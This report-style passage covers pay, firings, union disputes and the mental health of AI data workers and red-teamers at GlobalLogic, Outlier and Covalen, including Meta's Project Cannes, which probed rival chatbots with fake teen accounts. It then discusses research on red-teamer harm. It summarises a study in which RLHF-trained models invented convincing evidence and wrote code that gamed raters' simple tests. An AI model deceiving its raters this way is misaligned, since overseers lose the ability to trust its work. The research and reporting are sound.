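Between April and July 2025, AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents named 28 vendors, and the most common employers were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet average estimated times, and more than half of those who did felt that the times were often too short for accurate work. More than 60% had escalated or skipped tasks for lack of time, and 33% did so every week. A Telus worker said he had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, although the video could last three hours, and that he was paid for only five minutes if he took ten.

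A former Outlier worker described an even harsher rule for red-teaming. Workers had two hours to make a model fail, and if they couldn't, they earned nothing. Paying only for success encourages people to choose an easy, familiar attack over an original one that may not work. It also means a developer pays nothing for evidence that its model resisted a serious attempt.

The typical respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds also spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for this time. Three unpaid hours would reduce the typical wage to about $13.60, and eight to about $11.75. Sixty-two percent said their employer offered no mental health support, and 1% had a cap on the time they spent with sensitive content. Most said they could opt out of such content or move to another project, while 11% said they would lose their jobs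 if they refused to sign a consent form.

The survey sample is not representative. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and shared it through workers' networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't answer. The union was also campaigning for these workers at the time. The report does not give separate results for GlobalLogic, and it covers many kinds of data work besides safety.

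Some of the headline figures are also easy to misread. The summary says that 87% regularly get tasks for which they lack training, but this seems to count everyone who did not answer "never". The share who reported it at least several times a week was 46%, which is still high. The survey is good evidence that these problems occur at many vendors, but weak evidence of how common they are. Respondents' reasons for staying included remote work and flexible hours, and 34% reported a disability, which would make an office job difficult or impossible for some of them.

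### Layoffs, firings and the labour board

On 21 January 2025 Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned using the channels during working hours. In a recording of a staff meeting, a manager encouraged raters to keep chatting about films, food and pets but said pay and benefits were not appropriate subjects to share with everyone. Levario complained to Hitachi. The head of human resources replied at 8:59 on the Monday morning, and by one o'clock Levario had lost his job.

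GlobalLogic told Levario that he had broken its policy on social channels, according to Eidelson (2025), in *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges*. American law lets an employer restrict chatter at work, but an employer that allows other non-work subjects must generally allow talk about working conditions too. GlobalLogic later fired Michael Bailey, a super rater who had shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private union chat, and a third worker who had warned colleagues that taking on management duties might cost them the right to join a union. Bailey's recording is stronger evidence than a worker's memory of the meeting would be. Union membership tripled after Levario's dismissal, though from a small base. Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise* puts membership at about 60 early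 in the drive.

GlobalLogic cut hundreds of jobs in early 2025, and more than 200 contract workers on Google's AI products lost theirs around August. Lauzon got his notice on 15 August, and the only reason given was a "ramp-down on the project". Many workers suspected retaliation, and others believed they had trained their own replacements. Either could be true in some cases, but a cut of that size probably also hit many people with no connection to the union. The three individual firings are stronger evidence of retaliation than the layoffs, because each came soon after a specific act of protest. Google said that the workers were employees of GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, and that it audits suppliers against a code of conduct.

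The union took the dispute to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces workers' right to act together. Its first charge, filed in February 2025, alleges retaliation and coercive rules and was still open that December (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers*, 2025). A second charge, from March, adds an allegation of surveillance and also names Digitive. It was still open in February 2026 (NLRB, *GlobalLogic and Digitive as Joint Employer/GlobalLogic and Hitachi as Joint Employer*, 2025). A third, filed in May 2025 over a dismissal, was open in April 2026, according to the NLRB's docket. An individual in Florida, who may not have been a rater, filed another charge in December 2025, which was still listed as open on 24 November 2026 (NLRB, *Global Logic Inc*, 2025). There is no known ruling on any of the four charges.

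Delay matters because the National Labor Relations Board can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages. Appen fired Stackhouse and five other Google raters in June 2023 and reinstated them with back pay the same month. GlobalLogic's raters filed their charges just after President Trump had dismissed a board member, which left the board without enough members to decide cases.

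By April 2026 the board was issuing decisions again. *Google Will Appeal NLRB's Joint Employer Ruling* (Smith, 2026) reports that the board ruled that Google jointly employed a group of writers and analysts at the contractor Accenture and ordered it to bargain with their union, and that Google said it would appeal. Google and the union then filed rival petitions in different appeals courts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case* (2026). The ruling does not cover GlobalLogic's raters, but if the courts uphold it, the raters could argue that Google should bargain with them too. Without such a ruling, they could win better time limits from GlobalLogic and still lose the work, because Google would be free to move the contract to another vendor.

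## Covalen in Dublin: posing as dangerous users to train Meta's models

Covalen's annotators in Dublin were employees with a regular salary, which is what Steve McKinney wanted from Scale AI. Several hundred of their colleagues belonged to a union, and in 2026 they went on strike. Even so, when Covalen began cutting jobs, hundreds of people faced losing their jobs without redundancy pay.

Covalen is an outsourcing firm owned by the Irish recruitment company CPL. It supplies Meta with content moderators, who check posts on Facebook and Instagram, and with annotators, who train Meta's AI models. Eurofound's *Covalen, Internal restructuring in Ireland* (2026), a factsheet from an EU agency, puts Covalen's workforce at about 2,000 in Dublin and 2,500 in Limerick.

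### Whole shifts in character

In July 2025 several Covalen annotators told The Journal, an Irish news site, that they wrote prompts for Meta's AI and marked its answers against Meta's rules. Some had spent entire shifts pretending to be people looking for child abuse material, or suicidal people looking for ways to harm themselves. A woman who had worked at Covalen for 14 months wrote both prompts and responses, according to the Irish Examiner's *'AI bots trained to replace humans won't keep children safe online'*. The Outlier freelancers on Air Galoshes also wrote both.

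Playing a role takes more work than writing a single red-team prompt. In the flatmate example, a worker writing a single prompt could type one question about reading someone's messages and move on. To play the flatmate, she has to decide why he wants the messages, how he talks and what excuse he offers when the model refuses, and then keep thinking like him until the conversation ends.

Such conversations are useful for training because people with bad intentions don't always state them, and a model that refuses a blunt request may grant the same request when it comes with a believable story. But a worker can only write a convincing prompt by imagining the person who would send it. The former annotator said that trainers had to "think like a predator". Members of Anthropic's 2022 red team usually changed subject after about four messages and could avoid topics that upset them, so spending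 a whole shift in one role involves much more exposure to disturbing material.

### Project Cannes

Another Covalen project, internally named Cannes, involved sending prompts to other companies' chatbots. The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises WIRED's investigation of it. Hundreds of contractors set up fake under-18 accounts, sent prompts and pictures to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and logged the replies in spreadsheets. One round, which ended in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, many of them in the voice of a child in crisis. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more about eating disorders, and at least 239 about sex or romance.

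Meta called this responsible, standard testing and said it does not use such comparisons to train its own models. If so, these prompts were not safety-training examples, although writing them must have felt much the same. The results could still have influenced training indirectly, by showing Meta where it needed more examples because a rival's chatbot handled a topic such as eating disorders better. One former contractor suspected that Meta was feeding the rivals' answers into its own systems, but the contractor only filled in a spreadsheet and was poorly placed to know.

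Developers test one another's products, and it is useful to know how a chatbot answers a distressed child. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, objected that a long project using accounts disguised as children falls outside what people usually mean by industry-standard evaluation. She added that safety can become a cover for anticompetitive practices. The three companies had not agreed to the testing, and their terms of service forbid it.

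Two lawyers who read examples for WIRED said that the prompts did not amount to soliciting child abuse material or to illegal obscenity. One contractor said that colleagues had worried they might be generating or preserving abuse material. A clear legal explanation at the start would have taken little effort, and if Covalen gave one, it did not reassure everybody.

### Pay, distress and support

AI workers at outsourcing firms in Ireland earn about €32,000 a year on average, according to John Bohan, an organiser with the Communications Workers' Union (CWU). The Journal's *Covalen workers vote to strike after 720 workers on Meta projects told* gives his estimate, which is for the whole industry, not only Covalen. For a 40-hour week, that is about €15.40 an hour, only €1.25 more than the 2026 Irish minimum wage of €14.15, for work that can involve spending a day posing as a suicidal person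 or a child abuser.

One Covalen worker told The Journal in 2025 about dreams in which they were sometimes the victim and sometimes the perpetrator, which was far worse. Moderators who only watch violent footage also have nightmares, but role-play may do a different kind of harm because workers have to adopt the point of view of someone they find abhorrent, though one person's dreams cannot establish that.

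Covalen said publicly in 2026 that all employees had access to wellbeing support through its employee assistance programme. Such programmes typically offer a few confidential counselling sessions for any problem, such as debt or divorce. These may help, but they do not replace a limit on how long a person stays in one of these roles. Meta defended Cannes as legitimate testing but did not address its effect on the people who carried it out.

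### The first cuts and the January strikes

On 27 November 2025 Covalen told its Dublin staff that it planned about 400 redundancies. The Irish Times' *Communications union seeks meeting over proposed job losses at Meta contractor Covalen* (2025) reports that many of the people at risk did annotation work. A month earlier Meta had announced that it would cut some content moderation jobs in the United States because AI could do more of the work. Covalen said only that changes in demand are common and that it has to scale up and down.

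Covalen originally planned to cut 420 jobs but found other posts for 108 people, mainly those with longer service or sought-after European languages, according to The Irish Times' *Striking workers at Covalen critical of ‘bargain basement’ consultation on redundancies*. About 300 people lost their jobs.

Covalen offered them only what the law requires. According to the Communications Workers' Union's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026), that is two weeks' pay per year of service plus one extra week, with weekly pay capped at €600. Workers with less than two years' service get nothing. A worker on €32,000 a year earns about €615 a week, so after exactly two years she would receive five weeks at the cap, or €3,000.

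Members of the Communications Workers' Union (CWU) struck in mid-January 2026, in what The Journal describes as the first strike in Ireland's tech sector. They wanted better redundancy terms, a pay review, fairer sick leave and, above all, recognition of their union, so that it could negotiate for them in future. In *Covalen workers to strike in Dublin over union recognition* (2026), the union also accused Covalen of trying to dismiss workers nearing two years' service. Covalen said it respected the right to strike and remained committed to direct dialogue with its employees.

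### The April plan and the two-year rule

Three months later, on 27 April 2026, Covalen told staff that another 720 jobs were at risk, more than 500 of them in AI annotation and the rest in moderation, quality analysis and management. A worker told The Journal that managers at the meeting blamed "business conditions" and stressed that performance was not a factor. A few days earlier, Meta had announced that it would cut a tenth of its own workforce, about 8,000 people. RTÉ's *CWU calls on Govt to intervene over Covalen job cuts* later put Covalen's plan at 704 redundancies. Together with the first round, that is about 1,000 jobs, equal to half the Dublin workforce.

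Covalen again offered the legal minimum. A committee of 20 workers said that roughly 400 people would get no redundancy pay, including 58 who would miss the two-year mark by a few weeks. If the 400 had joined at a steady rate over two years, about four would have started each week, and hiring 58 would have taken more than 14 weeks. The large number who just missed the mark might support the union's earlier accusation, but Covalen may simply have hired many annotators in the middle of 2024, since outsourcing firms often hire in batches when a project begins.

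Irish law requires a 30-day consultation before collective redundancies. According to the union, Covalen counted the 30 days from the video call on 27 April. The workers said the period could not have begun until their representatives first met management, a week later. An extra week might have taken some of the 58 past two years of service.

The workers struck again on 15 May and planned another strike for 22 May. Covalen declined to attend talks at the Workplace Relations Commission, the state body that mediates such disputes. Ireland's Department of Enterprise told The Irish Times that the minister could not intervene in relations between employers and staff, and pointed to the commission and the Labour Court. Ian McArdle, the union's deputy general secretary, replied that procedures an employer can ignore are worthless. He had a point in this dispute, because Covalen could refuse the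 talks and still offer the minimum. The strikers also had little leverage, because the union had just over 300 members at Covalen and a strike puts little pressure on a company that is already trying to shed work.

### What better terms would have cost

Meta was laying off 350 of its own staff in Ireland at the same time and reportedly guaranteed each of them 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every year of service. On those terms, the annotator with 23 months' service would have received about €11,000.

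The workers argued that Covalen and CPL could afford more. Sixteen weeks' pay for 704 people on the average salary comes to about €6.9 million, roughly a quarter of CPL's 2024 profit of €26.1 million. CPL could have paid this, although it had warned in late 2025 that it would have to restructure. Accenture and Genpact, two other outsourcing firms with staff in Ireland, had offered more than the minimum when they laid people off. The Covalen workers also asked what compensation Meta pays when it reduces a contract. This was a sensible question because Meta may have saved more from the cuts than Covalen did.

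Telus, Meta's contractor in Barcelona, laid off 2,062 people in 2025 after its moderation contract with Meta ended, but it did negotiate a package with the main unions. A smaller union is suing Telus and Meta to have the redundancies cancelled, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026). The union calls the layoffs retaliation, because more than half of the workers had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination by language and origin.

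### Six months without Meta work

Meta bars anyone who leaves one of its contractors from working on its projects at another contractor for six months. Bohan said in The Irish Times' *Workers at Meta contractor Covalen not allowed to work for other platform* (2026) that recruiters lost interest in some workers from Covalen and Accenture as soon as the workers mentioned Meta. Some reportedly had job offers withdrawn. Industry sources told the newspaper that such rules are standard and that people can join another contractor straight away if they work for a different client. The union replied that much of the available work is for Meta.

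The rule is hardest on migrants, who make up a large part of Covalen's workforce. Someone on a general employment permit who loses a job has six months to find another, and a new two-year permit costs €1,000. The rule bars them from the work they know best for those same six months. This is hard to justify for people whose contractor no longer wants them, though a waiting period might make sense if it stopped contractors from poaching one another's staff in the middle of a project. The union asked Meta to drop the rule.

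By 22 May, workers estimated that Covalen had offered other posts within the company to at most 20 people in this round, compared with 108 in the first. A week later they took their protest to Meta's Dublin headquarters. It is unclear how many of the 704 posts had gone by December 2026, and there is no known agreement on union recognition or better redundancy terms.

### Did the annotators train their replacements?

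Nicholas Bennett translated French and Japanese into English for almost three decades, until machine translation took over most of the work. He joined Covalen's annotation team in 2024 and was out of a job again two years later, at 61, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI job disruption has come for Ireland's technology sector*. The former annotator who spoke to the Irish Examiner said that people doing such work were training bots that will "eventually take your job".

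RTÉ's *Covalen workers protest at Meta's HQ in Dublin* reports that Meta announced more advanced AI systems in March 2026 to enforce its rules on Facebook and Instagram, and later said it would rely less on outside vendors as it introduced them. Meta said that in early tests the systems had caught things that both its review teams and its existing automation missed. The Financial Times reported a plan for AI to do 90% of content moderation by the end of 2026.

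But these statements are about moderation, and most of the threatened jobs at Covalen were in annotation. Software that removes Instagram posts does not do the annotators' work of writing prompts and answers for a chatbot. Eurofound attributes the cuts to Meta's move away from moderation vendors, which explains the loss of moderators better than the loss of the 500 annotators.

Meta may have decided that it had enough examples, moved the work to another vendor, such as Scale AI, or started using models to write and judge the examples, a method known as AI feedback. McArdle said that Meta was cancelling vendor contracts to pay its AI bills. Meta planned to spend up to $135 billion in 2026, and it told its staff that job cuts would help to offset its investments. If McArdle is right, the annotators lost their jobs because Meta needed the money for AI, not because a model had learned to do their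 work.

The workers' claim is literally true only if their examples went into a system that then took over their tasks. The moderators have the stronger case, since AI models learn from moderators' decisions how to filter out harmful content, as RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) explains. The annotators' claim is technically plausible, because a reward model trained on their judgements could take over some of the marking. But no public record connects Covalen's data to any system that replaced its staff.

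The cuts at Covalen seem unlikely to have a purely local cause. Meta dropped Sama in the same month that Covalen announced its second round of cuts, and the Barcelona contract had already ended. But Meta said it dropped Sama because of Sama's standards, so the three events may not share a single cause.

Workers also doubt that AI can do the job, because people who post child abuse material are good at disguising it. The workers have an interest in saying so, but they also have experience doing the job. They and Meta could both be right if the new systems catch more harmful posts overall but still miss carefully disguised ones.

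Meta says people will always review the most severe cases, including child safety, credible threats of violence, and suicide. This partly addresses the workers' concern about users. But the remaining moderators would also see fewer harmless posts between the terrible ones. OpenAI's labellers similarly saw a far higher share of harmful text because of how OpenAI chose the passages.

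## Studies of mental health among people who write harmful prompts

Most accounts of distress at Sama, Outlier and Covalen come from people who spoke to a reporter, a union or a lawyer. Academic researchers usually recruit more broadly and ask everyone similar questions, which should give a fairer picture, but they have studied very few people who write harmful prompts. Gillespie and colleagues found little empirical research on how red-teaming affects the people who do it, and the existing studies are small. The studies are also not very independent of one another, because Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote their essay and four of the five other papers discussed here.

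### What content workers reported

*AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) studied people who moderate posts, label data or red-team AI systems. The researchers surveyed 67 and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, and later held workshops with 14. All but one of the 67 worked full time, and all had access to professional support such as therapy, so they were better placed than most people on Outlier or MTurk. Only nine did any red-teaming, and only four of them did it exclusively.

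About 61% of the 67 workers spent 30 to 40 hours a week reading or creating content, and the median worker did so for 3.5 hours a day without interruption. The nine red-teamers had a median of only 15 hours a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that red-teaming was not yet an established full-time job. Two years later, the Covalen annotators who spent whole shifts in character probably had far more exposure than these red-teamers.

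Symptoms were fairly mild on average. Workers rated their sleep at 3.46 out of 5, between "fair" and "good". They rated the frequency of nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts at 2.56 out of 7, which the researchers describe as rare. But people with more exposure slept worse, with a correlation of 0.36 for weekly hours and 0.43 for unbroken hours per day. Squared, these figures mean that weekly hours account for about 13% of the variation in sleep ratings, and unbroken hours for about 18%. This gives some support to regular breaks. However, people who work long stretches may also have less control over their jobs, and nobody compared them with people who spend the same hours on dull but harmless screen work.

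The survey also missed people who had already quit. Suppose 100 people start this work, 20 begin to sleep badly and 15 of those leave. A survey of the remaining 85 would find only five bad sleepers, or 6%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent people who stayed. The survey could also overstate distress if distressed workers were keener to answer.

Some interviews are more worrying than the averages. One worker read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then shared it with the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. Another worker liked using a prepared list of prompts because it was reassuring not to have come up with them, even though that person still had to read the model's answers.

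### Is writing harm worse than reading it?

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* that writing harmful prompts may cause guilt and shame that looking at harmful text would not, though they collected no new data. A moderator looks at something another person made, while a red-teamer helps to create the harmful text. She has to imagine being a harmful person, talk to the model as that person would, record the result and start again.

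The main concept in these studies is moral injury, which the Outlier workers also allege in their lawsuit. Litz and colleagues proposed it in work on war veterans. Their definition covers people who commit an immoral act, fail to prevent one, or only witness one. A Sama labeller who read about child abuse all day and could do nothing about it might therefore suffer moral injury too, so the concept alone does not show that people who write harmful text are worse off than those who read it.

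Pendse and colleagues cite studies of other groups to show that taking part in harm, rather than only seeing it, affects mental health. American veterans who had killed someone had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. This is the right kind of comparison because it separates the effect of killing from the effect of seeing violence. Unlike those veterans, however, red-teamers know that they have hurt nobody and that their work should prevent harm. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of trauma, depression and anxiety, but they kill real animals, and their work is often dangerous and badly paid, which could explain some of their distress.

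A virtual-reality experiment comes closer, because its participants knew that their victim was not real. Researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, asking people to give electric shocks to a simulated learner for wrong answers. The participants showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. Their reaction was weaker but still measurable when they communicated with the learner only through text, much as people do with a chatbot. People can evidently react to harm they know is fictional, but stress during an experiment is not lasting illness. The situation also differs from red-teaming, since someone who asks a model for a bomb recipe has no victim, even a simulated one.

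Actors offer a parallel to prompt writers who role-play. Some who played patients for medical trainees began to have symptoms like those they portrayed, and others had nightmares about their characters' traumas. The Covalen worker who dreamed of being the perpetrator described something similar. These cases show that playing a role can affect someone outside work, but not how often this happens.

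The direct evidence about red-teamers comes mainly from the interviews in *AURA* and a newspaper essay by two people who had done the work. Pendse and colleagues conclude that red-teamers are experiencing traumatic distress. Some clearly are, but this evidence cannot show how many. In the workshops held by Zhang and colleagues, moral injury was one of the three problems, out of eleven, that participants agreed with least. But the participants were mainly moderators, annotators and content designers, and only one identified as an AI tester, so this is weak evidence against moral injury among red-teamers.

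Anthropic treated reading attacks as the riskier job in 2022, when it gave the people who read them more protection than the people who wrote them. Writers who choose their own subjects know roughly what is coming and can stop when they like, but readers have less to blame themselves for. Readers may be troubled more by scenes they cannot forget, and writers more by guilt. Anthropic's survey found little distress, but it covered only the readers, so it cannot show which job is more harmful.

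Anthropic's reasoning depends on the writer having a choice. Outlier's workers say they could not decline a category, and some Covalen annotators stayed in one role all day. The argument that writing is worse is therefore most convincing for role-play that an employer assigns, which researchers have also studied least.

### Who gets this work inside firms

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, at technology companies, universities and government projects. The work often fell to students, recent graduates and women, who had little authority. One red team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers whose job was to defend the system.

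Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support. One red-teamer said staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and some felt they were adding to their colleagues' distress.

On one team, managers gradually moved women into testing for AI-generated pornography, which had mostly been men's work. Some men had been uncomfortable and had left or moved to other tasks, and one had said that the material affected his sex life. Managers saw the women as more stable and less likely to quit. If this is right, women were given more of the work because they seemed more resilient. But the account comes mainly from one person, and only two of the 17 interviewees were women. It shows how such a division of labour can develop, but not whether it is typical.

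Firms also tended to bring in red-teamers late, when fixing a serious flaw would delay the launch. On a weather prediction project, a red team found a way to pause the system's sensors. Managers told the team to stop its attacks and made clear they wanted the defenders to win. These practices could affect workers' mental health as well as the systems' safety. Participants in the *AURA* workshops strongly agreed that lacking closure about the good their work did was a problem. People who spend a week writing vile prompts can take comfort in having made a model safer only if managers act on the results.

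### Why warnings are vague or missing

A clear warning lets a worker turn down a task before seeing it. In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design sensitive tasks for crowdwork platforms, 16 in industry and seven at universities. Nine had designed tasks that asked for adversarial prompts. One designer thought an accurate task description was warning enough. Another put words such as "toxicity" in the keyword field, and a third mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. A few gave explicit warnings, naming hate speech or telling workers that the task might cause fear and depression.

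Much of the vagueness was deliberate. Some designers worried that a warning would influence people's answers. Telling people to expect bias in a job advertisement, for example, could spoil a test of whether they notice it. That is a fair concern in a study of spontaneous reactions, but a poor reason not to warn red-teamers, since someone who is about to write a request for self-harm instructions has to know the subject anyway.

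Designers also feared that warnings would shrink the pool of workers and slow the project. One assumed crowdworkers had already seen such things online. Little prevented designers from acting on these assumptions. One said his company had guidelines but nothing would happen to anyone who ignored them. Only one described a department that checked every part of a task before launch. All the university designers said their ethics boards had exempted their projects from the stricter rules for research on people.

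Designers could also easily miss the harm afterwards. One designer used a platform that showed the feedback form only at the end of a task, so anyone who quit in distress never saw it. Another stopped asking for feedback because he expected workers to exaggerate. A third learned from feedback that a worker believed a task had given him PTSD.

In *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held individual sessions to show possible warnings and filters to 29 people: 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three employees of crowdwork platforms. The participants disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One designer thought it referred to private information about workers, and another thought of the warnings before films on Netflix. Workers generally wanted specific descriptions so that they could judge what they could handle.

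A platform executive suggested giving workers the odds of seeing a particular kind of harmful content, such as 1 in 100. This would be more informative than the word "sensitive", but it could mislead. If the chance is 1 in 100 for each item, a worker who reviews 200 items has an 87% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Giving the odds for a whole shift would avoid this problem.

It is unclear whether specific warnings drive workers away. Designers feared they would, but neither research team compared sign-ups with and without a warning. One designer in *Locating Risk* noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests that poor warnings can also damage the data.

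Warnings may not make the material easier to bear. Qian, Suh and colleagues note that researchers dispute how well content warnings work on social media, and that some warnings may increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have experienced trauma. At work, though, warnings are mainly useful because they let people decline a task, so they help much less when a worker cannot afford to turn it down.

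### Opt-outs, breaks and rotation

One designer in *Locating Risk* told workers that they could leave at any time without harm to their record, but those who left early lost their pay. A worker in the design sessions found part of a task very stressful but felt that she "had no option than to complete it". Several workers wanted partial payment if they stopped because of the content. Some designers were willing to pay it, and one pointed out that an unfinished task still provides useful data. Scale says its workers already have the right to stop, and partial payment would make that right much more useful to them.

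Workers in these sessions also wanted higher pay for sensitive tasks. Some suggested $30 to $50 an hour, while one had been earning $12.50. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2% to 5% more, which would add at most 63 cents to that worker's hourly rate. Other designers worried that higher pay would tempt people into work that harms them. The platform executive suggested letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same money. But a worker who needs money would still have a reason to choose the harmful question, because it takes less time.

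Filters that hide whole categories of task avoid some of this pressure, but they depend on workers knowing their limits in advance. One worker realised that she never wanted to see people getting injured only after a task showed her a violent fight. A filter should therefore be easy to change later, and it also has to work. A platform representative admitted that a simple opt-in question at sign-up mostly gives the company some legal protection.

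Workers may find it hard to take the breaks they are offered. Many in *AURA* felt pressure to keep working because managers measured their hours or the amount of content they reviewed. Rotation could reduce each person's exposure without her having to ask. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers a variety of projects, adapting advice meant for social workers. However, if a company needs the same number of harmful prompts, rotation spreads the work over more people. This reduces the total harm if ten hours of exposure do more than twice the harm of five, but it could increase the total if a single terrible conversation is enough to cause lasting harm.

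Counselling is the most common protection, but its effect is hard to judge. About 72% of the workers in *AURA* had used professional support, compared with five of the nine red-teamers, but nine people are too few to establish a difference. One interviewee said that wellbeing sessions were not for vendors' staff. Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey of content moderators in which distress was lower among those who talked to colleagues or had mental health services available, but not among those who used the services. The most distressed people are the most likely to seek counselling, so this result does not show that counselling is ineffective. Organisers of the DEF CON red-teaming event took it as a good sign that nobody used the therapists on call, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that stigma can keep people away.

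### Stepping out of a role

Actors have routines for leaving a character behind. De-roling means doing something to remind themselves who they are apart from the role, and debriefing means talking with others about how it felt to play it. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could use a separate username and chat application for this work, or imagine the malicious user as another person working alongside them. Teams could discuss how it felt when an attack succeeded as well as how they did it. Some journalists similarly imagine putting on a raincoat before they handle traumatic images.

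These routines are inexpensive and seem unlikely to do harm, but they take time. An Outlier worker who earns only while the timer runs would have to de-role without pay. Non-disclosure agreements could also hinder debriefing. Pendse and colleagues think that such agreements may not cover feelings, which would allow red-teamers from different companies to support one another, but a worker might not want to risk her contract by relying on that interpretation. A ritual would also be a poor substitute for spending less time in character, though a manager could offer it as one.

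### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

According to Pendse and colleagues, a 2024 OpenAI paper on the company's use of outside red-teamers describes the importance of giving them "mental health resources, fair compensation, and informed consent", because the work may cause psychological harm. That phrase does not specify how much counselling people get, how long it lasts or whether they are paid if they stop working.

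Anthropic's commitments concern crowd workers. They are the $16 minimum that AFP reported and the wellbeing standards for vendors that Anthropic described to Stanford's transparency researchers. The standards bind the vendor, so a worker may not know what they are and usually could not enforce them.

OpenAI's principles cover the outside experts and other red-teamers it recruits. Anthropic's standards cover crowd workers, a larger and probably more vulnerable group, but only through a vendor. Anthropic's approach is better for these workers if it checks that vendors comply. Such checks matter because a company's understanding of conditions at a vendor can be very different from the workers' accounts, as OpenAI's was about the counselling at Sama.

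### What a better study would measure

None of these papers reports a trial in which some red-teamers received a protection and others did not. Zhang and colleagues discussed their recommendations with workers but did not test them in a company, and the warnings in *Worker Discretion Advised* were mock-ups. Researchers have studied ways to protect moderators, such as blurring images or playing Tetris after seeing something upsetting, but blurring doesn't help someone writing a text prompt. For now, the case for any particular protection for prompt writers depends on workers' opinions and evidence from other jobs.

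A study could test whether writing harmful prompts is worse for mental health than reading them by randomly assigning volunteers to write harmful prompts, read other people's or write harmless ones, with the same hours and pay. Volunteers would fill in standard questionnaires on trauma and moral injury before the work, during it and several months later. Researchers would also have to keep in touch with people who quit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a modest difference between two groups (0.4 standard deviations), they would need about 100 people in each group, compared with the nine red-teamers in *AURA*.

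Assigning people to potentially harmful work for research is ethically difficult, even if they volunteer. A company that already employs red-teamers could randomise the protections instead. Half the teams might get paid opt-outs immediately and the other half three months later, so that researchers could compare the two groups. The researchers could also count the prompts each team wrote in each category, to see whether the most important subjects get too few prompts when workers can refuse them, as employers fear.

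Companies have reasons to avoid studying these workers' mental health. Gillespie and colleagues warn that monitoring workers' wellbeing can turn into surveillance, and that bad results may expose an employer to legal claims. If the company could see individual answers, workers who depend on it for their next task would have good reason to say they feel fine. A university could keep those answers and give the company only group averages.

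## Experiments on hurried raters and on workers who use AI to write

GlobalLogic's raters complained that short time limits made careful work impossible. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning raters three, ten or thirty minutes for the same safety ratings and comparing the results. No known experiment has done this for either rating or writing safety examples. The evidence comes from experiments on other tasks and from safety studies that recorded how long people took but didn't vary the time allowed.

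### Three minutes to judge an argument

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how often raters with little time accepted wrong answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, recruited through Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged roughly 3,800 words, so someone reading at 240 words a minute would read less than a fifth of one in that time. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases.

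Low pay is unlikely to explain the mistakes. A correct judgement on the reading task earned $3 and a wrong one $1.50, so a rater who was always right and used the full three minutes made $60 an hour.

The raters judged answers from small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the reading task, the researchers ran this training twice with different reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

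| Task and source of the reward | Raters' error rate before RLHF | Raters' error rate after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

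The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models barely improved at either task, yet raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers after training. In the first row, the raters then did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both before and after, so they were not putting in less effort. After training, the reading model argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the raters' simple tests but failed harder ones.

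The experiment doesn't show that hurried ratings teach models to deceive. All raters on a task had the same time limit, so nobody knows how many mistakes another ten minutes would have prevented. The judgements used to train the first reward model came from people with no time limit, yet training with that model still produced the largest rise in wrong approvals. Wen and colleagues did not test how hurry affects training data.

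The result also concerns questions with one right answer, which people can establish if they have unlimited time or a full set of tests. Many safety ratings have no single right answer, and a rater can recognise a flat refusal in seconds. The result applies best to safety ratings that depend on facts, such as the dose of lisinopril that Bard's raters had to assess. A model rewarded for raters' approval could learn to state the wrong dose more persuasively.

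### What time and bonuses do in other tasks

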